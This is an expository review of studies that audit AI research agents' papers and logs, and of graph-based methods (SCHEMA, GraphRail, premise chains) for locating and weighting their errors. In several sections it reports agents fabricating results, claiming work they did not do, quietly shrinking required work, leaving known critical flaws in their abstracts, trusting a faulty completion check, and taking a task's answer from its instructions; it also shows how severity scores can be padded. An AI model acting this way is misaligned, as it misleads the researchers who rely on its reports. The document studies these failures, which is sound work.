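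An AI reviewer called the Stanford Agentic Reviewer first scored each manuscript from 0 to 10 without seeing any files. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45. Human-written papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, averaged 5.42 after weighting for the acceptance rate. These similar averages are weak evidence of similar quality, because the AI reviewer gave accepted human papers only 0.25 points more than rejected ones, whereas human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points apart.

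Next, the three agents reviewed all the papers with access to the files. Two of the researchers also checked every paper against its files by hand. The first two columns of the table give average scores, and the others give the share of papers in which the researchers found each problem.

| Agent | Score from manuscript alone | Score with files | Paper contradicts files | False references | Too few experiments |
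|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

The lower scores with files are weak evidence, because both the reviewers and the material they saw changed. Codex's scores averaged 2.89 and Kimi Code's averaged 5.69, a much bigger difference than any drop in the table.

The contradictions that people found by hand are more convincing. In one paper on compilers, Claude Code claimed to have tested 87 benchmarks, but its files supported only 20. Nobody could have discovered this from the manuscript, which the Stanford reviewer scored 5.60.

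The AI reviewers with access to the files gave the same paper 5.33, well above their average for Claude Code, even though their instructions made mismatched numbers grounds for rejection. Another paper, by Kimi Code on privacy, scored 5.30 from the manuscript alone, but all three reviewers who could open its files gave it 0, the score for work that is trivial, wrong or fabricated.

Codex's papers rarely contradicted their files, partly because Codex attempted less. Many of its papers were small pilot studies, and the researchers judged that 41% had too few experiments. An audit that looked only for contradictions would therefore favour an agent that ran one small experiment and described it accurately.

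A cleaner comparison would use the same papers and vary only what the auditor can see. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes an experiment by Luo and colleagues on hidden flaws in the methods of two automated research systems. Audits based on the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, little better than guessing on a balanced set of cases. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when the auditor had records of the work.

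### Papers that do not match the work

In *Into the Unknown*, a study from October 2026, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had stronger models write the papers. They asked ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-up studies to their own papers. The scientists supplied 15 unpublished ideas in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, along with the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions, which included rules of conduct, such as ensuring that every number in its paper could be traced to a log. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers restarted them for up to five rounds if their work was incomplete.

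Nine models each attempted all 15 projects, producing 135 papers. GPT-6 Astra judged each paper four times against a checklist, and an item passed only if at least three of the four judgments were favourable. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a follow-up study of the same papers, the judge also had to justify each verdict in writing and cite the evidence.

Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. The judge found that 90 papers did not match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Many papers had more than one of these problems. Of the 15 papers by GPT-6 Astra, 11 passed, as did 6 by GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 by Claude Opus 5.5. No papers by Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 passed.

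A paper failed if it missed a single item on the integrity checklist. Lowering the requirement to 90% of the items makes little difference, because although 31 papers pass instead of 21, they all come from the same three models. A more serious concern is that GPT-6 Astra judged its own papers and ranked first. Its lead may partly reflect a bias toward its own way of working, and a second judge from another company would help to settle this.

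An agent can miss its own omissions, as Claude Fable 5 did in one project. It planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the script it wrote to launch the experiments included them at only one. It then wrote a second program to check that all the experiments had finished, but this program took its list of experiments from the launch script instead of the plan. The program therefore reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, even though four planned experiments were missing. The agent continued to rely on this check in later reviews. To catch the mistake, an auditor would have to compare the results with the plan.

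Lee and colleagues read 64 of the trajectories themselves and found similar overconfidence in 58. Agents treated a limited check as proof that they had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34 trajectories, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but recorded the problem or carried on instead of fixing it. In 21, it replaced the required work with something smaller or easier without permission.

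Admitting a shortfall is honest. Scientists often have to narrow a study, but these agents had no deadline forcing them to do so. When the researchers compared projects by the same agent, those that took more time were no more likely to meet the conditions.

### Problems that agents find and leave in place

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, a larger study, also found that agents noticed problems and carried on. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) created AutoResearchEval, a collection of 800 trajectories from 100 research tasks. They based most of the tasks on recent papers, telling the agent what scientists knew at the time and what remained puzzling, but not the published answer. The agent had to plan a study, run it, write a report and review its own work.

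Six models used the Claude Code scaffold: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5-mini used Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash used Gemini CLI. Runs averaged about 92 steps.

Experts read complete trajectories, along with the code and data, and wrote down every kind of failure they saw. They grouped these into 45 patterns, such as inventing a citation, testing a method in a way it could not fail, or hiding a negative result. An AI judge then searched all 800 trajectories for these patterns. It could open the agent's files and run code, and it had to cite specific evidence for each finding, such as a file name or a line in a log.

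The judge found an average of about 16 failure patterns per run. In the most common, found in 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a critical problem while reviewing its own work and then reported its conclusion unchanged. In 78.1%, the agent exaggerated its findings or concealed negative ones. In 72.1%, its code differed from the method it described. Models differed much more in how often they invented results outright. The judge found invented results in 3 of the 100 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, 3 by Claude Sonnet 5 and 36 by Qwen3.7-Max.

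In one run, an agent compared two ways of forecasting the energy a building needs for heating and cooling. It reported that a simple statistical model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. The arithmetic was right, but the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent noted that such networks usually explain more than 60%. In its review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but it left the 22.4% at the top of the abstract instead of retraining the network or comparing the simple model with a basic forecast.

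A measurable target does not guarantee better conduct. In one of the thirty tasks with such a target, the agent had to learn the solution to an equation from training data. Instead, it found the exact solution in the task's instructions and submitted that formula without reading the data, which gave an almost perfect prediction.

Fei and colleagues believe these failures come mainly from the models, because the same patterns appeared in all eight systems. But their experiment can't separate the effects of the models from those of the scaffolds, since no model ran in more than one scaffold. They also suggest a fix that would not require a new model. If an agent writes that its result is uninterpretable, the scaffold could reject the report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. They did not test this, but if it worked, it would directly challenge the view of Ríos-García and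 colleagues that changes to the scaffold cannot fix the reasoning.

The failure rates depend on the judge's accuracy. On 50 trajectories labelled by three experts, the judge found 80.7% of the failures the experts had identified, and 85.4% of the failures it reported were correct. A simpler judge that read only the transcript found 63.5% of the experts' failures. Access to the files probably helped, but the better judge also had detailed instructions and could take many steps, so the files may not explain the whole improvement.

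Fei and colleagues do not give the judge's accuracy for each pattern. They are less confident in the patterns that involve an agent's depth of thought, because experts find these harder to label. The pattern found in 82.5% of runs is one of these, so its exact frequency is doubtful. Cases like the heating forecast, where the agent's review contradicts its abstract, are still easy to confirm.

A reviewer can also miss problems in the files it is given. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) describes a test in which AI reviewers received a manuscript and a fabricated dataset. The final decimal digits of all the results were identical, which a person would quickly find suspicious. Nearly all the agents missed this pattern and criticised smaller problems. Only Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code scaffold noticed it, and the same model in the Hermes Agent scaffold did not. This is a single case, but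 it suggests that the scaffold can matter when an agent checks research, even though the scaffold made little difference to how well agents did research in the study of eight domains.

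## Locating an error in a body of knowledge and in an argument

An evaluator can locate a false claim from an agent's log in the field's knowledge by identifying the concept it concerns and everything scientists have connected to that concept. The evaluator can also locate the claim in the agent's argument by finding which of the agent's later claims and decisions rely on it.

An error's place in a body of knowledge can differ widely from its place in an argument. In the HIF-1α case, the false claim about the phosphate group concerns a protein that biologists have linked to oxygen sensing, cancer and the growth of blood vessels. Yet the rest of the run doesn't depend on the claim, because the agent could have named the pathway without it. If an agent misread the concentration of a drug solution, the error would have no obvious place in the body of biological knowledge, but it would make every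 dose the agent calculated afterwards wrong.

### SCHEMA's map of biomedical concepts

To find the concept behind an error, Feng and colleagues built a concept graph of biomedicine. Each link is a triple made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (cytokines, activates, NF-κB). A program builds the graph in four stages:

1. It collects seed terms from existing sets of test questions, such as PathVQA, which asks about medical images. Rules pick out terms with a recognisable form, like gene names, and a language model searches the remaining text.
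2. It searches PubMed, the preprint server bioRxiv and similar collections for papers on each seed. It ranks the papers mainly by how close they are in meaning to the seed, with a small bonus for journals that scientists cite often.
3. A language model extracts triples from the papers and gives each one a confidence score, which the program stores with the link. The program also adds triples from the test questions and their answers.
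4. It merges nodes with very similar names, but only if they are of the same type.

The type rule matters because a gene often shares its name with the protein it encodes. A program that identified them by name alone would merge the two and then treat a drug that destroys the protein as if it acted on the gene.

In one of the sample questions that Feng and colleagues print, the four answer options include both "AKT signaling pathway" and "AKT signaling pathways". The program takes its wrong options from the graph, so the graph seems to contain the same pathway twice by mistake, with its links divided between two nodes.

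The same question is also based on a triple that reverses the finding in its source passage. The passage reports that inhibiting the Wnt signalling pathway reduces calcification of blood vessels, but the extracted triple is (Wnt signaling pathway, reduces, vascular calcification). SCHEMA's judge sometimes receives triples like this as evidence, so it could penalize an agent that correctly wrote that Wnt signalling promotes calcification.

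### Matching a claim to a concept

SCHEMA first looks for a node whose name or alias matches the claim. If it finds none, it uses an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares the claim's embedding *a* with each node's embedding *b* by cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The program assigns the claim to the closest node as long as the similarity is at least 0.6. Otherwise the claim is off-graph.

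This threshold is probably too low. SCHEMA uses an embedding model from the BGE-Large family. According to the documentation for BAAI's *bge-large-en-v1.5*, similarity scores in this family tend to fall between about 0.6 and 1, even for unrelated sentences. The documentation suggests thresholds such as 0.8, 0.85 or 0.9 for picking out similar text. Version 1.5 reduces the problem, but Feng and colleagues may not have used it, since they name the model only as "BGE-Large". They set a much stricter threshold of 0.85 for deciding whether two spellings refer to the same concept.

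Feng and colleagues defend the low threshold as a way to catch paraphrases and alternative names. It may also attach a claim about an unfamiliar compound to the nearest familiar one, giving the claim unrelated links. A person could measure how often this happens by checking a few hundred matches by hand.

### Why enzymes dominate the errors

Before introducing the graph, Feng and colleagues tested the model Intern-S1-Pro on 346 questions about proteins and examined the 141 runs that failed. About a third of the failures came from problems with the workflow, such as reasoning that broke off early. The rest came from flawed knowledge of the subject.

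Feng and colleagues found 248 wrong concepts and grouped them by theme. Enzymes and catalysis accounted for nearly half, while many other concepts appeared fewer than five times each. They conclude that errors cluster around a few "knowledge hubs".

But enzymes are a large part of protein science, so the agent may have written about them more often. The study counts the errors in each theme but not the claims the agent made about it. Suppose an agent makes 500 claims about enzymes, 120 of them wrong, and 20 claims about membrane transport, 10 of them wrong. Enzymes would account for most of the errors, but the agent would be wrong about them 24% of the time, compared with 50% for membrane transport.

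This correction can considerably change which stages of research appear most error-prone. Wang and colleagues adjusted for how often each stage appeared in their logs and found that agents often searched for information but were much more likely to go wrong when making decisions or writing the final answer.

"Enzymes and catalysis" is also a broad theme covering many nodes, and the study doesn't report how many links those nodes have. It therefore can't support the claim in the paper's abstract that errors concentrate on hubs, or highly connected concepts.

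In a later experiment, Feng and colleagues compared ten models' accuracy on questions with strong, weak or no ties to the graph. Six of the models, including Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama-4-Scout, did worse on weakly tied questions than on either of the other kinds. Kimi-K2.5's accuracy fell from 63% on strongly tied questions to 16% on weakly tied ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that partial evidence makes agents overconfident, but they did not test this explanation.

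### What the number of links measures

SCHEMA gives more weight to errors on concepts with many links, assuming that other knowledge depends on them. However, the number of links also reflects how the program built the graph. A concept that appears in the test questions gets its own literature search, and a popular research topic has more papers to extract triples from. If two proteins are equally important in the cell but scientists have studied one for forty years and the other for two, the first will almost certainly have more links.

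An auditor could partly correct for this by comparing each concept's links with the number of papers about it, or by retrieving the same number of papers for every concept and checking whether the same hubs emerge.

The graph is also likely to miss new knowledge, which is a serious problem for evaluating agents meant to make discoveries. When Feng and colleagues add a new set of test questions, the program searches the literature only for seed terms that it doesn't already have, so it could miss a new paper about a familiar protein. Even among the benchmark's own questions, Feng and colleagues classify as off-graph 242 of the 800 on proteins and 185 of the 495 in the PathVQA extension.

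An off-graph claim may be a fabrication, a recent finding or a detail too specific for the graph to include. SCHEMA still checks such claims against other evidence, but an auditor can't tell from the graph which kind a claim is.

### Following a question through GraphRail

A general map of biomedicine doesn't show what a particular agent had read when it made a claim. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (Jeon, Yoo and Lee, 2026) describes GraphRail, which builds three small graphs for each run. One contains what the question asks for, another contains facts from the documents the agent has retrieved, and the third contains the claims in the agent's reasoning. A fine-tuned language model extracts the triples for all three, and fixed rules then compare the graphs.

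Consider an invented question: which chromosome carries the gene for the protein that binds HIF-1α after the cell has attached a hydroxyl group to it? Answering it takes two steps, or hops, because the agent has to identify the protein before it can locate the gene. GraphRail would write the question as two requirements, with placeholders for the unknowns:

- (ENT₁, binds, hydroxylated HIF-1α)
- (ENT₁, has its gene on, ENT₂)

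The agent's first search returns a paper reporting that the protein VHL binds hydroxylated HIF-1α. GraphRail matches this fact to the first requirement and replaces ENT₁ with VHL in both requirements, so the second becomes (VHL, has its gene on, ENT₂).

GraphRail then looks for triples that match the second requirement. It selects the three candidates closest in overall meaning and compares each one field by field, ignoring the unknown. A candidate's score is that of its weakest field:

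A(q, c) = min s_f(q, c),

where q is the requirement, c is the candidate and s_f is the similarity of field f. The best candidate counts as a match if it scores at least 0.60.

Suppose a document contains (VHL, has mutations in, kidney cancer). Its subject is a perfect match and scores 1.0, but its relation might score only 0.5. Averaging the two scores gives 0.75, which would pass, whereas taking the minimum gives 0.5, which correctly fails.

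For the second requirement, GraphRail would then check six possible verdicts in the order shown and return the first that applies.

| State | What the documents report | What the agent writes |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The gene is on chromosome 3 | The gene is on chromosome 11 |
| Unsupported | Nothing about the gene's location | The gene is on chromosome 3 |
| Grounded | The gene is on chromosome 3 | The gene is on chromosome 3 |
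| Unused | The gene is on chromosome 3 | Nothing about the gene's location |
| Open | Nothing about the gene's location | It still needs to find the chromosome |
| Missing | Nothing about the gene's location | Nothing about the gene's location |

The agent's answer in the unsupported case is correct, since the VHL gene is on chromosome 3, but the agent had no evidence for it when it wrote the claim. When GraphRail audits a finished run, it compares each claim only with documents the agent had retrieved before making that claim, so a paper found later doesn't count as support.

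GraphRail marks a whole run as flawed if any claim is unsupported or conflicts with the documents, or if a requirement is still missing at the end, but it doesn't count unused evidence against the run. Its standard is stricter than that of Wang and colleagues, who don't count recovered mistakes as errors in themselves. GraphRail also checks concrete claims that the question didn't ask for, so it could catch the sentence about the phosphate group in the original HIF-1α run.

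The six states suggest different remedies. An agent with a missing requirement should search again, while one with unused evidence should reread what it has. Jeon and colleagues tested this by adding a short standard message about the current state to the agent's input during a run. On one set of multi-hop questions, the Search-R1 agent gave exactly the right answer 46.4% of the time with these messages and 38.8% without them. An agent based on ReAct did worse with the messages on two of the three question sets, perhaps because its rigid format made them harder to act on.

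All the questions in these tests draw on Wikipedia, and GraphRail's rules may not suit scientific claims as well. The extractor sometimes swaps a triple's subject and object, so the program compares each entity with both positions, which means "A inhibits B" can match "B inhibits A". This does little harm in questions about where somebody was born, but a biologist may care mainly about which protein inhibits the other.

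The 0.60 threshold is also a risk, although Jeon and colleagues use version 1.5 of the embedding model, which inflates scores less. If the relation in the kidney cancer triple scored 0.65 instead of 0.5, and no document gave the gene's location, GraphRail would accept "kidney cancer" as the chromosome. It would then report a conflict when the agent wrote "chromosome 3".

GraphRail records a dependency between two hops when they share a placeholder such as ENT₁. It doesn't record other ways an agent builds on its own claims, for example by ruling out a drug because of a remark it made ten steps earlier.

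### Tracing which steps depend on which

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) trace these dependencies in more detail for mathematical solutions. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, they link each step to its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it.

The same idea applies to the misread drug solution. Suppose that a paper describes a solution with 20 mg of a drug per millilitre, and the agent writes:

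1. The solution contains 2 mg per millilitre.
2. The plate has 24 wells.
3. Each well gets 0.1 millilitres, which contains 0.2 mg of the drug.
4. The plate needs 4.8 mg in total.

Step 3 relies on step 1, and step 4 relies on steps 2 and 3. Mukherjee and colleagues would call step 1 a native error, because the mistake is in the step itself. Steps 3 and 4 are accumulation errors, because their arithmetic is right but each relies on a wrong premise. The plate needs 48 mg. Step 2 is correct and doesn't depend on the mistake. An auditor who stopped at the first error would not check the other three steps.

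Judge models often miss accumulation errors, which are steps that rest on an earlier mistake, when they read a solution from start to finish. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on school-level mathematics solutions with wrong final answers. GPT-4o correctly labelled only 13% of accumulation errors when it saw all the preceding steps. It labelled 45% correctly when it instead picked out each step's premises and checked the step against those alone, and a program then followed the links between steps to find the ones affected by a mistake. For Llama 3.1 70B, the second method raised the figure from 12% to 58%, but the model also rejected more correct steps.

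These models are old, and another model, o1-preview, supplied the correct labels, with people checking only a sample. The result still supports dividing the work so that somebody identifies the native errors and draws the links between steps, and a simple program then finds every step that inherits a mistake.

Drawing the right links is harder. When Mukherjee and colleagues asked GPT-4o about each pair of steps separately, it often linked steps that were related only through a third. In the drug example, it would link step 1 directly to step 4. *DAG-Math* (2025) instructs its annotating model to list only the earlier steps that each step directly depends on. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026), which draws similar graphs of mathematical reasoning, tells the model not to solve the problem again or substitute a neater derivation, so that the graph shows how the agent actually reached its answer.

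Graders can rely less on a judge model in physics because many steps are formulas. *PRISM-Physics* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) represents a solution as a graph in which each formula points to the ones that depend on it. Fixed algebraic rules determine whether two formulas are equivalent, so a grader can recognise that d = vt and v = d/t express the same relation. The resulting scores agreed more closely with human experts' scores. Few claims in a biomedical log are formulas, so auditors still need a model or a person to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

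*Graph of Verification* (2025) checks each statement after its premises and accepts a solution only if every part passes, which is too strict for research logs that contain abandoned hypotheses. The graphs in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) suit research better because they mark failed attempts in a different colour and branch each new attempt from the point where the agent started again, not from the dead end.

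For search agents, a link also has to reflect when the agent obtained its evidence. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats each hop as verified only when a retrieved document contains the fact, so an agent gets no credit just for searching early. In its version for mathematics, a step that reuses a faulty result is trusted less the further it is from the error. That may be useful for training, but distance is a poor guide to whether a step is wrong. In the drug example, the total for the plate is wrong by the same factor of ten as the dose for each well.

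The model that draws the graph also receives the run's outcome, which could lead it to find an error in every failed run and overlook errors in successful ones.

A program can catch some mistakes in the graphs, such as claim A resting on claim B while B rests on A. Bąba (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, planted structural faults like this in graphs that people had drawn. A language model found nearly all of them, but it also wrongly flagged almost one in ten correct graphs and sometimes gave different answers for the same input. An exact check by a program was faster and avoids both problems. It can't determine whether a link is true, though, so somebody still has to compare a sample of links with the log.

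Another approach is to compare several attempts at the same problem. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates five solutions, turns each into a graph, and combines the links that have enough support across the five into one graph, which is used to write a better solution. An auditor could use the combined graph to find unusual steps in a run, but an unusual step may be the one original idea. A mistake that the model makes in all five attempts would also look reliable.

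### When two related claims are not connected

Two concepts can be neighbours in SCHEMA's graph without the agent having reasoned from one to the other. Suppose an agent makes a false remark about NF-κB and later makes a claim about cytokines. The graph links the two concepts, but the agent may have taken its claim about cytokines directly from a paper. Correcting the remark about NF-κB would then change nothing else in the run.

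A correlation between errors at two stages doesn't prove that one stage depends on the other. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026) scores models that read text and images on separate stages of engineering and physics problems. Scores for interpreting the physics correlated strongly with scores for the final answer (r = 0.60), although the study's dependency graph has no direct link between these stages. The paper's explanation is that the same earlier mistakes affect both.

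An auditor who wants to show that an agent used a false claim has to find a later step in the log that relies on it. Wang and colleagues' auditing method records these later uses for each claim. In the drug example, the record would connect the misread concentration to the total for the plate, even if "concentration of the solution" had no node in any concept graph.

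## Weighting errors by severity

After finding the errors in a run, an evaluator has to decide how much each one should count. A misread drug concentration would make every dose on the plate wrong, while a misspelt author's name in the same log wouldn't affect the experiment. A score that counts both errors equally is a poor guide to whether to rely on the run.

SCHEMA gives an error more weight if it involves a concept with many links, because Feng and colleagues expect the error to spread to every line of reasoning that passes through that concept. Other researchers weight errors by what evidence the agent overlooked, how quickly it recovered from a false lead, or how much damage a person thinks the error did.

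### SCHEMA's two scores

SCHEMA's unweighted severity score is the average of the penalties ρ (0 for a supported claim, 0.5 for an unverifiable one and 1 for a refuted one) over the run's n claims:

HS = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₙ) / n

For the weighted score, each claim also has a weight w that depends on its concept's degree d, meaning its number of links:

w = 1 + log(1 + d)

A claim that matches no concept in the graph has a weight of 1. The weighted score is then

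HSʷ = (w₁ρ₁ + w₂ρ₂ + … + wₙρₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The logarithm keeps a few enormous hubs from dominating the result. With natural logarithms, a concept with 99 links has only 1.7 times the weight of a concept with 9.

Suppose an agent makes four claims. Three are about concepts with 99 links, 9 links and 1 link, and the other is about a concept that is not on the graph. The evidence refutes one of the four, and the rest are true. The unweighted score is 0.25 whichever claim is false, but the weighted score depends heavily on which one it is.

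| Concept of the false claim | Weight | Unweighted score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 links | 5.61 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 9 links | 3.30 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 1 link | 1.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Off the graph | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The same mistake therefore costs more than five times as much on the hub as off the graph.

Because both scores are averages, an agent can improve them without correcting anything. If the agent with the false hub claim adds four true claims about concepts with 99 links, its weighted score drops from 0.48 to 0.16 and its unweighted score from 0.25 to 0.125. This kind of padding is easy, since textbook facts about famous proteins are easy to get right. An evaluator could guard against it by also reporting the total penalty, the sum of wρ, which stays at 5.61 however many true claims the agent adds. However, the total makes long runs look worse than short ones.

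Feng and colleagues consider a different way to game the score, which is to invent claims about concepts that aren't in the graph. They argue that this can't lower the weighted score without raising the unweighted one. Extra false claims do raise both scores, but if the agent makes its one mistake about an off-graph concept instead of a hub, the weighted score falls from 0.48 to 0.09 while the unweighted score stays at 0.25. Padding lowers both scores, so comparing them wouldn't expose it.

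The weight also depends on an arbitrary choice by the extractor, which has to name the most important concept in each claim. Suppose an agent wrongly writes that a newly synthesised compound inhibits NF-κB. If the extractor files the claim under NF-κB, and NF-κB has 99 links, the claim's weight is 5.61. If the extractor files it under the compound, which isn't in the graph, the weight is 1.

### What weighting changes for ten models

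Feng and colleagues report a hallucination rate and the two severity scores for ten models on SCHEMA's protein questions and its PathVQA extension, which covers pathology.

| Model | Protein: rate | Protein: HS | Protein: HSʷ | Pathology: rate | Pathology: HS | Pathology: HSʷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.086 | 0.179 | 0.268 | 0.024 | 0.122 | 0.287 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.078 | 0.187 | 0.352 | 0.021 | 0.163 | 0.434 |
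| Intern-S1-Pro | 0.061 | 0.206 | 0.262 | 0.125 | 0.322 | 0.343 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.056 | 0.242 | 0.277 | 0.009 | 0.256 | 0.432 |
| GPT-4o | 0.132 | 0.270 | 0.290 | 0.019 | 0.171 | 0.323 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.296 | 0.059 | 0.280 | 0.291 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.309 | 0.096 | 0.360 | 0.375 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.083 | 0.283 | 0.303 | 0.017 | 0.247 | 0.407 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.068 | 0.297 | 0.326 | 0.048 | 0.274 | 0.326 |
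| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.068 | 0.353 | 0.362 | 0.080 | 0.394 | 0.408 |

Weighting changes Grok-4.1-Fast's rank the most. It ranks second on both sets of questions by the unweighted score, but by the weighted score it ranks ninth on the protein questions and last on the pathology questions. Llama-4-Scout rises from seventh to second on the pathology questions. No model except Grok moves more than two places on the protein questions.

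For every model on both sets, the weighted score is higher than the unweighted one. A little algebra shows what that means. For a single run,

HSʷ = HS + Cov(w, ρ) / w̄,

where w̄ is the average weight and Cov(w, ρ) is the covariance of weights and penalties, which is positive when heavier claims tend to have larger penalties. Weighting therefore raises the score only if the penalties fall mostly on well-connected concepts. Taken at face value, the table supports the idea that agents go wrong more often on hubs, and it does so better than the count of errors about enzymes did, because the scores also include the claims that the agents got right.

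The same algebra shows that GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest weighted score on the pathology questions because it has few penalties to begin with, and that those penalties fall disproportionately on hubs. This contradicts Feng and colleagues' explanation that the model confines its errors to peripheral concepts. Weighting more than doubles its score, from 0.122 to 0.287, and only Grok's rises by a larger factor.

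Small differences in the table mean little because Feng and colleagues ran each model once and give no error bars. If they kept to SCHEMA's default of scoring only failed runs, they also scored each model on a different set of questions. Gemini-3-Flash answered about 75% of the protein questions correctly, which leaves about 200 failed runs to score. Kimi-K2.5 answered about 30% correctly, which leaves about 560, many of them on questions that Gemini answered correctly. A fairer comparison would score every model on the same questions, whether or not it got them right.

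### How much of the score comes from unverifiable claims

On the pathology questions, Qwen3.6-Plus has the lowest hallucination rate of the ten models (0.009) but the second-worst weighted severity (0.432). Feng and colleagues take this as proof that counting errors isn't enough, because in their view Qwen makes few errors but makes them where they do great damage.

Qwen's high severity score may come mostly from claims the judge couldn't find evidence for, rather than from false claims about important concepts. The paper never gives a formula for the hallucination rate, but the natural reading is the share of claims that the evidence refutes. On that reading, refuted claims add only 0.009 to Qwen's unweighted score of 0.256. The other 0.247 must come from unverifiable claims, which count for half a point each, so they would have to make up about 49% of Qwen's claims.

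Perhaps the rate covers all runs, counting correct ones as zero, while the severity scores cover only failed runs. Qwen failed about 45% of these questions, so its rate among failed runs would then be about 0.02, and unverifiable claims would still make up more than 90% of its unweighted score. If the rate is the share of refuted claims, unverifiable claims make up more than half of the unweighted score for all ten models on both sets of questions.

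Even this reading doesn't fully explain the table. For weighting to raise Qwen's score from 0.256 to 0.432, the penalized claims would need around five times the average weight of the supported claims. For Grok on the same questions, they would need around nine times. A weight of nine corresponds to a concept with almost 3,000 links, and even then the supported claims would all have to be off the graph. It seems more likely that the columns average over different runs or claims, or that the rate measures something else.

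Another result suggests the same thing. Feng and colleagues sort protein concepts into four groups by how hard it is to refute a claim about them. A single database lookup can settle a claim about an identifier, for example, while other claims require tracing a causal chain or checking a study's methods. The average weighted severity rises from 0.381 in the easiest group to 0.436 in the hardest. But the worst model in the table scores only 0.362 on the protein questions, below all four averages, which would be impossible if the figures covered the same claims.

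The weight SCHEMA gives to unverifiable claims matters most for discoveries, which are unverifiable almost by definition because no paper reports them yet. If an agent correctly proposes an unknown function for a famous protein with 99 links, the judge finds nothing on the subject and the claim adds 0.5 × 5.61 = 2.80 to the weighted total. That is nearly three times the penalty for a false claim about an obscure, off-graph compound, which adds 1.

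An evaluator can report unsupported claims and wrong claims as separate counts, each with and without severity weights. A scientist might run an experiment to test a claim that nobody has shown to be true, but might correct one that is wrong. Agents should still give evidence for their claims, and an unsupported claim about a well-studied protein deserves suspicion.

### Hubs or rare concepts?

Feng and colleagues give two different accounts of which errors are the most severe. In their first experiment, they corrected false claims in failed runs and had the agent continue. Corrections to hub concepts fixed the answer fairly often, while corrections to rare concepts almost never did. They concluded that "sparse peripheral concepts dominate failure severity", but later in the paper they introduce a formula that gives those concepts the smallest weights.

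They answer that the weight measures an error's leverage, or how far its consequences spread, which is separate from how easy the error is to repair. This distinction is fair. A wrong entry in a widely used table of constants spreads a long way, but anyone who spots it can fix it in a minute. Still, a score called "severity" should reflect both properties, because an error that reaches twice as many conclusions as another may do less harm overall if people catch it three times as often.

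The repair experiment may also support a different conclusion from the one Feng and colleagues draw. A repair succeeds only if correcting the claim changes the final answer. When correcting a claim about a rare concept leaves the answer wrong, the error could be hard to repair, or it could be unrelated to the failure. If it is unrelated, the experiment supports the formula, because the errors about hubs were the ones that affected the answers. But repairs could also fail for other reasons, such as a lack of good evidence for correcting a claim about a rare concept. The rare concepts also appeared too seldom for the experiment to settle the question.

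The weight also doesn't depend on whether the agent used the claim. The misread drug concentration would probably have a weight of 1, far less than the remark about HIF-1α, which the agent's answer didn't need.

### Penalising neglected evidence

A score based on claims misses evidence that the agent left out, so Zhan and colleagues add a separate penalty for it. Their program sorts the retrieved passages into clusters with similar content and ranks the clusters by relevance to the question. An agent has used a cluster if at least one of its passages supported a claim. The penalty for an ignored cluster is

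P = S × N / R,

where S is the cluster's size, R is its rank (1 is the most relevant) and N is the number of lower-ranked clusters that the agent did use. Zhan and colleagues call these cases inversions, since the agent preferred worse evidence to better. They add up the penalties and divide by the total for the worst possible pattern of neglect, so the final score lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose an agent retrieves four clusters on whether a drug lowers blood pressure. If it ignores only the most relevant cluster, which has six passages, the penalty is 6 × 3 / 1 = 18. If it ignores only the third most relevant cluster, and that cluster also has six passages, the penalty is 6 × 1 / 3 = 2. Ignoring only the least relevant cluster carries no penalty. Unlike SCHEMA's weight, this penalty depends on what the agent retrieved and what it used in place of the ignored cluster.

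Salesforce's system had the lowest and therefore best score, 0.10, followed by Qwen's (0.24), Gemini's (0.28), OpenAI's (0.31), Perplexity's (0.39) and Grok's (0.48). Salesforce's system may have scored well because it searches more narrowly and so has less to ignore. It often neglected conditions in the users' questions, so its good score doesn't show that it researched those questions well.

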